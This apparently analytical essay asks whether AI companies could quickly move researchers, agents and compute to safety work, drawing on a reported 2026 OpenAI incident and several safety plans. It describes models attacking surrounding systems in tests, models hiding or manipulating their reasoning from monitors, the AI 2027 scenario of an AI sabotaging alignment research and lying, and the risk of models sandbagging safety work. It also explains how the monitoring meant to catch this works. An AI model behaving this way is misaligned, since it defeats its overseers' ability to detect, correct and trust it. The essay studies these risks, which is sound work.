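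The Next Web correctly interprets this as compute moving elsewhere when a company restricts one model. But the figures divide chips by model, not by purpose, so they don't show how much compute went to safety work. An alignment experiment on an older model would count towards the 17.2% rise. OpenAI was also moving safety and alignment projects into its new secure environments first, so some of the chips that stayed on Astra were probably used for safety work too.

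In the company's new monitoring system, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. A serious alarm pages staff from the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

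OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model to produce output) being monitored. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, points out that this is a smaller share of all the company's internal inference, and a smaller share still of all its compute. If a company has 10,000 chips and uses 2,500 of them for monitored inference, the monitoring needs another 500, or 5% of the total.

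Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that 5 to 10% of compute had shifted from training to safety work. OpenAI did not repeat this figure in its August posts about the response. The figure could be a share of all the company's compute or only of its training compute. Either would be a substantial shift at a company whose Superalignment team reportedly received 1% or 2%.

But monitoring alone could account for all of it, as it does in the example, and monitoring is mostly automatic. So Chen's figure could be accurate even if alignment researchers had received no extra chips for their own experiments. That interpretation is extreme, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also devoting more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act. Still, a percentage of compute cannot be converted into a number of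 researchers.

Investigating the incident used relatively little compute. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on it. The company's annual revenue was by then running at more than $40 billion, so even the higher estimate equals little more than three hours' revenue. The delays to training must have cost far more. OpenAI called the cost of the new security work "great" but gave no figure.

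### Who changed work?

OpenAI's account of the incident has one sentence on reassignments: "We redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment." Altman was a little more specific when he spoke to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to The Deep View, he said the slowdown had redirected a significant amount of compute and researchers to alignment research and monitoring systems. This is the best evidence that some researchers changed work, because he mentioned researchers and not just staff. But "significant" could mean 20 people or 300, and some of them may have been building monitoring software rather than doing alignment research.

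OpenAI temporarily moved 25% of its production engineering team to security, which is the most precise staffing figure. This figure, too, is missing from the company's August posts. Production engineers keep live systems running, so securing a research cluster is fairly close to their usual work.

The 25% is a share of one team, not of the company or its researchers. If the team had 200 members, 50 people moved, which would be less than 2% of OpenAI's staff in December 2025. Security is part of safety work, so this was a real surge to safety. But the group may have included no researchers, and may have added nobody to alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

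Counting people also misses the large share of work done by AI agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by OpenAI's research staff, according to figures summarized by The Next Web. That is about three quarters of the total working time. A research organization like this can redirect much of its effort by giving its agents different tasks, without anyone changing teams. The restrictions don't seem to have left many researchers idle, since experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

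Agents did very little of the high-level planning, though. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. A researcher new to alignment would still have had to decide which experiments were worth running.

### Did the extra effort make Astra safer?

By 1 September OpenAI could report a large improvement. It had used the hardest tasks from the test that led to the July incident to check whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra did not try in any.

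OpenAI describes Astra's better behaviour as the culmination of several long-running projects, including changes to pre-training. People who changed work in late July could have influenced the last stages of training and the testing, but not much before that. Crediting them with the improvement would be the same mistake as crediting the code red of December 2025 with GPT-5.2. OpenAI also designed the test, and a model that behaves well in a simulated environment may behave differently elsewhere.

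After the incident, OpenAI accelerated practical alignment work. Its researchers were building training tasks that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible, and others that teach it to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over it. They were also teaching models to stay within their original permissions on long tasks. OpenAI said it was accelerating existing work, so the people leading it were probably already alignment researchers. Staff from other teams could have helped them build the tasks.

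Such research may soon matter more, because monitoring is becoming less dependable. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained why in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release. OpenAI has tried not to train models on how their private reasoning looks, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But that reasoning now blends with communication that the company has to supervise, and models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at doing more without putting it into words. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". If he is right, monitoring, the part of the response that OpenAI could expand within weeks, will become less reliable as models improve.

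### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI was also rearranging its safety staff during the emergency. In July it moved safety back into its research organization, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left at the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Saachi Jain held the post by mid-August. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The company was reportedly streamlining before going public.

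OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* says the company made only one leadership change. As of 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

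The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. In both, separate senior staff are responsible for each kind of danger. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. He is the only person known to have changed what he worked on in the reorganization, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The remaining dispute is whether specialists who report to the same head of safety still make up a team.

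The argument for putting reviewers in product teams applies here too, and a central team can produce warnings that nobody acts on. The risk of not having a central team is that nobody below the head of safety has to consider a model's dangers as a whole. About a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI decided that Astra might be critical, so it could still make that kind of judgement. The Next Web notes that the company didn't say who had made it.

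### Three dismissals in October

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, an independent research group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, published their report in August.

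OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. OpenAI did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR or to the incident.

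In a joint letter on 8 October, the former employees denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information or doing anything improper in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

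The Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that the researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety, while the company called their conduct a "breach of trust". Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information, and the fired researchers have an obvious reason to defend their conduct.

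The effect on other employees is worrying in either case. The letter warned that abrupt dismissals were making current staff afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify limiting outside auditors' access. Without specific reasons for the dismissals, the remaining staff have to guess which conversations could get them fired. OpenAI's failure between May and July was that an internal warning did not get far enough. If employees now share less, that failure is more likely to happen again, even if the company has moved many people to safety work.

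### Was OpenAI faster than in its code red over ChatGPT?

OpenAI acted much faster in July 2026 than in December 2025, if the count starts with the alert that led it to the problem. It shut down part of its research systems one day after that alert, whereas Altman's ChatGPT memo had taken 13 days.

| | ChatGPT code red, December 2025 | Safety response, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger to order | 13 days | 1 day from the 19 July alert; about 8 weeks from the first warning |
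| First result | GPT-5.2 on day 10, nearly finished beforehand | Monitoring of all Astra agents by day 18, extending earlier monitoring |
| Main work delayed | Advertising, some agents and Sora | Astra and the largest training run |
| Length | 94 days, with 56 planned | 39 days until the large run restarted, then a second pause in September |
| Staff moved | Number unknown | Number unknown, but including a quarter of production engineering |

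Much of the difference comes from what leaders ordered. A few engineers can stop a training run once leaders decide to, while improving a chatbot may require hundreds of people to find and fix separate faults. It is fairer to compare what OpenAI built in each emergency, and there the two look similar. In both, the company had something to show within three weeks because its staff had already done most of the work.

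OpenAI also delayed more important work in the summer's safety emergency than in December, when it postponed secondary projects. This time it held up its next flagship model and its largest planned training run. Astra still came out 27 days after OpenAI first said the model might be critical, a short delay for a model that would normally take many months to build. In its August posts, OpenAI did not say when the response would end or when the reassigned staff would return to their old work.

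### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Axios reported that summer that Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure, found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic initially said, on 14 August, that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to pause.

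Anthropic didn't hold that position for long. Fortune reported that by 2 September the company had also paused some training and had announced that METR would help with an outside review of its incidents. A company can do both without moving researchers to safety, so neither measure is evidence that Anthropic moved any. Anthropic was also preparing to go public. Heath thought investors would probably have reacted strongly if a listed company had made OpenAI's announcement, so Anthropic had a financial reason to avoid making a similar one.

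Google DeepMind's reported plan in August to transfer its responsibility team to global affairs went in nearly the opposite direction.

At Meta, some of the drafted engineers may have gone back to their old security teams in June, soon after the attack on Instagram accounts. But Zuckerberg presented their release as correcting a mistake in the draft, not as a response to the attack.

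## Would a code red for safety work as fast as one for products?

A code red would probably work as fast for some kinds of safety work as it does for products. Engineers could start securing systems within days, and people who train models could be building monitors or tests within weeks. But newcomers to open-ended alignment research would probably need at least six months to learn which problems are worth working on, and most labs have too few experienced people to teach a large group quickly. An eight-week surge would therefore suit safety engineering but might slow alignment research.

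### Why it might be just as fast

Executives can change priorities as quickly for safety as for anything else. In July 2026 OpenAI shut down part of its research systems one day after the decisive alert. Stopping a large training run also frees some of the people and chips it would have used.

The skills overlap a lot too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) summarizes the two main approaches to alignment training that Jakub Pachocki described in his September essay. Developers can use one model to check whether the model in training follows safety rules, or put safety instructions into the training data. Capabilities researchers already build automated graders and training data to make models better at programming. For alignment training, they would use much the same software and change what the grader rewards.

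An even simpler kind of monitoring uses linear probes, small detectors that each do one simple calculation on a model's internal activity. Hobbhahn (2025) recommends them in *What's the short timeline plan?*, and a company could run thousands of them with almost no extra compute. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and at the time he thought nobody had tried very hard to make such monitors work in practice. OpenAI has since built a system with detectors of this general kind, but the field still has many obvious jobs left undone, so it should be able to use newcomers.

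Researchers who move to safety work can also bring their AI agents and give them safety tasks the same afternoon. The median OpenAI researcher used coding agents modestly at the start of 2026 but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices outside developers pay, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

### Why it might be slower

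Teams in product surges could measure whether they were succeeding. OpenAI, for example, could track daily users, response times and outages. Measures of safety are easier to misread. Hobbhahn gives the example of a developer who punishes a model whenever it is caught scheming, which means secretly working towards goals its developers don't share. The model may scheme less, or it may get better at hiding it. Detected incidents fall in both cases, so someone fresh from product work could easily mistake better hiding for less scheming.

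A code red for safety also offers a weaker commercial reward. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the leading company has no narrow, selfish reason to redirect its efforts to protection, because a competitor could catch up. It is also hard to base bonuses on preventing accidents. OpenAI had a stronger incentive than usual in August 2026, when Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules had to wait until it did.

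People who joined the ChatGPT surge mostly did familiar work for managers who already had product faults for them to fix. Safety teams may not have enough well-defined tasks ready. Clymer (2025) writes in *Planning for extreme AI risks* that developers who suddenly had powerful AI assistance would waste a lot of it, because very few people have thought deeply about how to evaluate safety. Developers would probably waste much of 200 extra researchers' time for the same reason.

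The teams taking in new researchers would also be small. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed, so even 50 newcomers would have outnumbered the people training them two to one. Brooks's law is a bigger problem for a team that size than for a large product group.

### How soon could a newcomer help?

Nobody seems to have measured how long capabilities researchers take to become useful in safety work. The times in this table are rough judgements for a competent person who has chips, access to the systems and a manager with a task ready.

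| Work | Typical early task | Useful after | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Closing known gaps | Days to 2 weeks, for engineers who run live systems | Resisting the best government hackers |
| Monitoring | Building a detector for one kind of misbehaviour | 2 to 4 weeks | Keeping false alarms rare |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Getting a model to do its best on an existing test | 2 to 6 weeks | Judging what the result means |
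| Alignment training | Building training tasks | 1 to 3 months | Telling good behaviour from hidden bad behaviour |
| Open-ended alignment research | Running an experiment that someone else designed | 6 months to 2 years, for independent work | Choosing the question |

The best evidence is on **security**, since OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work during its 2026 response. But extra people can't make up for years of missing preparation. The research organization RAND describes five levels of security for AI models, and the top two are meant to withstand attacks by governments. Hobbhahn thinks a company needs at least level four by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. He also thinks nobody could implement all of RAND's level five recommendations within two or three years. Clymer, who says he is not a security expert, reports that the experts he consulted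 consider close work with government agencies essential for extreme security. Those agencies would have to test the company's defences by attacking them while they were still being built, so the company can't wait until the last minute to involve them.

**Monitoring** is easy to divide among newcomers, because one can work on detecting attempts to escape oversight while another works on detecting attempts to gain access to new systems. The idea behind each detector is simple, but collecting good examples and setting the alarm threshold take work. Hobbhahn wanted every lab to have a full team for monitoring. OpenAI already had a system to extend when it began monitoring all its Astra agents, so a lab that started from nothing would need longer.

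Capabilities researchers might have an advantage in **dangerous-capability testing**. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to get its best performance, which capabilities researchers already do in their jobs. There is also plenty of testing work to do. Hobbhahn guesses that building the tests for a monitoring method takes at least as much effort as inventing the method. However, a lab also needs biologists to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and few of them work on its programming team.

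In **alignment training**, newcomers would know the tools but not the pitfalls. Hobbhahn expects the main bottleneck to be tests and practice environments reliable enough to guide repeated improvements. Newcomers could build many of these under supervision, but someone more experienced would have to judge whether a model that passes has learned to behave well or only to recognize the test.

The pivot penalty is most relevant to open-ended alignment research, where nobody can give a newcomer a list of faults. Hobbhahn gives fundamental research low priority if very advanced AI is only two or three years away, because the results might come too late. An expert whose interview Reed summarizes thinks that alignment researchers inside AI companies already face diminishing returns and that safety talent should move to government. If so, even fully trained newcomers would add proportionally less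 than the researchers already there. Still, outsiders can notice assumptions that a small field has stopped questioning, so keeping them all out would be a mistake.

### What an eight-week surge would achieve

Larkmoor, the invented company from earlier, employs 1,000 researchers. Suppose that 50 of them work on safety and that its chief executive moves 200 more to safety for eight weeks. The calculation depends on four further assumptions, none of which comes from data:

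- An experienced person can train two newcomers at a time, and training takes six weeks.
- Each newcomer takes up 30% of one teacher's time.
- Newcomers produce nothing until they finish training. After that, they produce as much as anyone else on the team.
- Newcomers who have finished training can teach others.

The 50 experienced researchers have trained 100 of the 200 newcomers by week 6, and all 200 are ready by week 12. But the surge ends in week 8, when half of them are still untrained.

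The surge leaves Larkmoor slightly worse off than no surge would have. Teaching takes 100 × 0.3 × 6 = 180 person-weeks in the first six weeks. Over the next two weeks, the trained newcomers produce 200 person-weeks of work, but teaching the other hundred takes another 60. Larkmoor ends up 40 person-weeks behind, a tenth of the 400 its 50 safety researchers would have produced on their own. The surge would have broken even during the ninth week.

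| Assumption changed | Ready at week 8 | Net person-weeks by week 8 | Net person-weeks by week 26, if everyone stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 200 | −40 | 3,040 |
| Training takes 2 weeks | 200 of 200 | 880 | 4,480 |
| Training takes 12 weeks | 0 of 200 | −240 | 880 |
| Each teacher can train only one newcomer | 50 of 200 | −50 | 2,440 |
| Only 100 people move | 100 of 100 | 20 | 1,820 |

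The length of training matters most. The surge more than triples the safety team's output if training takes two weeks, which might be realistic for some monitoring work, but it is a clear loss if training takes 12. For an eight-week surge, Larkmoor would do better to move 100 people than 200, because the second hundred take up teachers' time and leave before they can contribute.

The length of the surge matters almost as much. If Larkmoor's lasted 94 days, as OpenAI's ChatGPT code red did, it would gain about 525 person-weeks under the original assumptions. Letting trained newcomers teach wouldn't change that figure, because the original 50 could train the second hundred themselves. But if Larkmoor moved 400 people, the extra teachers would get them all ready by week 12 instead of week 24.

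The calculation assumes that newcomers produce nothing while they learn and then match their colleagues. The first assumption is too pessimistic for security work, and the second is too optimistic for alignment research. Larkmoor should probably send most people to security, monitoring and testing, and a smaller group of volunteers to alignment research for at least six months. The calculation also leaves out that the 200 people would do 1,600 fewer person-weeks of capabilities work in those eight weeks, which executives might see as a benefit if they were frightened of their own next model.

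### A fictional emergency that worked

The best-known scenario of a sudden switch to safety is the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025). In autumn 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain finds signs that its most advanced AI, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment research. Someone leaks a memo about them to The New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to slow down.

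OpenBrain quickly vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and brings them in, "quintupling total expertise". The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier work, catch them telling contradictory lies, and persuade the company to shut Agent-4 down. With the larger team, OpenBrain can also explore dozens of research ideas in parallel. It builds a model called Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

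Larkmoor's surge also made its safety team five times larger, from 50 people to 250. But OpenBrain added people who already knew the subject and needed almost no training. It also started with a tiny team, since several dozen people can quintuple a group's expertise only if the group has about 10 or 15 members.

A real company might struggle to copy this. Outside researchers already have jobs, many of them at competitors, and they would need access to closely guarded secrets. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI over his dealings with METR suggests that such access would cause conflict even in an emergency.

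OpenBrain's decision also causes it to lose its lead over a Chinese rival. The US president helps it recover by shutting down the AI projects of five American competitors and selling OpenBrain most of their chips. In the story, the company can put safety first only because the government removes its domestic competition. *AI 2027* states that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. The ending is an attempt to work out what would be most likely to keep humans in control from the same starting point, though *AI 2027* does consider slowing down a better choice than racing.

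### Plans by safety researchers

Hobbhahn wrote his plan for a company that believes it will soon build human-level AI and will accept a delay of no more than three months. He lists the tasks he considers essential, including monitoring, security and a better understanding of scheming, and puts less urgent ones in a second layer. A manager could turn much of this list into assignments. But he leaves the safety budget open, and he describes the post as low-effort and mainly a request for better plans. One reader objected that the plan assumes governments won't react in time, and so leaves out work such as explaining the risks to officials or preparing verification for an international agreement.

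Hobbhahn also suggests that a company with reliable automated researchers might dismiss its least trustworthy employees and give the others more compute. This is nearly the opposite of a surge. It would make sense if one careless or malicious person could do enormous damage, and that risk is also a reason to be careful about giving hundreds of newcomers access to safety systems.

Clymer's plan is for Magma, an imaginary responsible developer. He recommends that Magma spend most of its early safety resources on preparation, especially warning people about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building extreme security. He argues that if very advanced AI is near, most safety progress will probably come in the final years, when human researchers have AI assistance. If AI makes safety research ten times faster for eight months, a company can make more than six years of ordinary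 progress in that time, but only if it has its questions and tests ready.

Critics could reasonably say that Clymer's plan puts safety off for too long. Until AI had made research about three times faster, Magma's safety work should not slow its development of more capable models by more than about 5%. Clymer admits that this sounds reckless, but he argues that the dangers are still low at that stage and that Magma needs to stay near the front to have any influence later.

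*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a rough draft plan, with a clearer trigger, for a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead of its competitors. Once its models can take over both AI research and technical safety work, the company stops making them more capable and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. The draft also discusses a more drastic option, in which the company lets its rivals overtake it and redirects all its resources to safety. The roadmap's two authors call this "self-immolation" and doubt that chief executives would allow it. They say even their main plan could well end in an AI takeover, and they expect companies to do "something much less reasonable."

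In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) considers what happens if a company never declares a safety emergency. He imagines ten employees who are seriously worried about misaligned AI, with perhaps 3% of the company's compute and little political influence. They could use only measures that need few resources and create almost no work for anyone else. Other researchers could help by developing such measures in advance.

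Several readers thought even this was optimistic. One, drawing on experience at Google, replied that almost every useful safety measure makes somebody's work harder, and that 0.3% of compute was more realistic. Another pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team. People who shared Shlegeris's view answered that some safety work, such as monitoring how staff use models, is obviously valuable to the company, so the ten might get more than their share.

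| Plan | Tasks | Resources | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | The enlarged team chooses among dozens of ideas | Several dozen outside experts | A leaked memo and a 6–4 vote |
| Hobbhahn | Detailed list in two layers | Budget left open | Leaders should agree on one in advance |
| Clymer | Awareness, use of AI for safety, security | At first, up to about a 5% loss of speed | AI makes research about three times faster |
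| AI 2040 roadmap | Preventing disaster, making AI trustworthy | Most of a lead of 1 to 12 months | AI can take over research and safety work |
| Shlegeris | Cheap measures that need little cooperation | Ten people, perhaps 3% of compute | None, since no emergency is declared |

All five concern imaginary companies, so none can name the person who would run the enlarged teams. A real company could name that person now, and write down who would join from which team and which chips they would get on which day. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that a promised share of compute is worth little without a schedule and a named recipient.

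LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) sorts the experts governments might need in an AI crisis into eight categories, ranging from foundational research and safety engineering to testing and red teaming. LawAI stresses flexibility because nobody knows which crisis will come, which is a good argument against training everyone for a single scenario. Beyond these categories, officials also need names, security clearances and employers willing to release people.

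### Redirecting agents instead of people

Cotra would redirect AI labour more than human labour. Once AI has automated most AI research, she wants companies to move as much AI labour as they can from building better models to protective work. This work includes alignment, finding and fixing software flaws, defending against engineered diseases and improving collective decisions. She thinks this is more or less the stated safety plan of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Pachocki's essay supports her description of OpenAI, which hopes to use an automated researcher to develop better safeguards.

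New copies of an agent don't each need six weeks of teaching, so this would avoid much of Larkmoor's problem. Cotra's plan does need AI to be very useful but not yet uncontrollable for at least six months or a year. If AI went from useful to overwhelmingly powerful in a few weeks, nobody would have time to redirect it. The plan also needs models that are good at more than improving other models.

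The most serious problem is that a misaligned model might do safety work badly on purpose. Cotra points out that this applies to biodefence as much as to alignment, because a model that aimed to threaten people later would have a reason to weaken their defences now. People would have to check the model's work, and checking all of it would lose much of the speed. A company that planned to rely on agents would therefore still need many people who could judge safety research, and those people take the longest to train.

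The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. In the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI development, then spend a decade working cautiously on alignment. Ten years would be plenty of time to train thousands of alignment researchers. But the plan depends on an agreement between two governments, whereas a company can reassign its staff on its own.

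### Would researchers agree to move?

Many researchers want their employers to take safety more seriously. In their letter of July 2026, employees including Pachocki warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted by Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they didn't offer to change jobs. Someone who wants all companies to slow down may still prefer capabilities work as long as the companies don't.

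*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how much influence top researchers have gained. They are scarce, and the best-paid have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work more closely with state lawmakers. The company recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California.

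Researchers may be claiming too much credit. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policies depend on what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies said executives were also responding to public hostility to AI. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

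The same scarcity could help or hinder a safety code red. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety to keep their best researchers, so some researchers might stay because they were moved to safety work. But researchers with such bargaining power can also refuse a transfer, or leave for a company that doesn't ask for one. Even some of the ordinary software engineers whom Meta drafted resigned.

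Willingness also depends on how companies treat people who raise concerns. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticized its safety practices, and several colleagues still there endorsed the criticism. OpenAI's three dismissals followed weeks later. Whatever the reason, a capabilities researcher considering a move would have noticed that safety work could be the riskier job.

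Signatures and resignations are therefore weak evidence of how many researchers would move to safety work. A company could get much better evidence by asking its researchers which safety tasks they would take on in an emergency and for how long. It could then hold a two-week trial and count how many took part.
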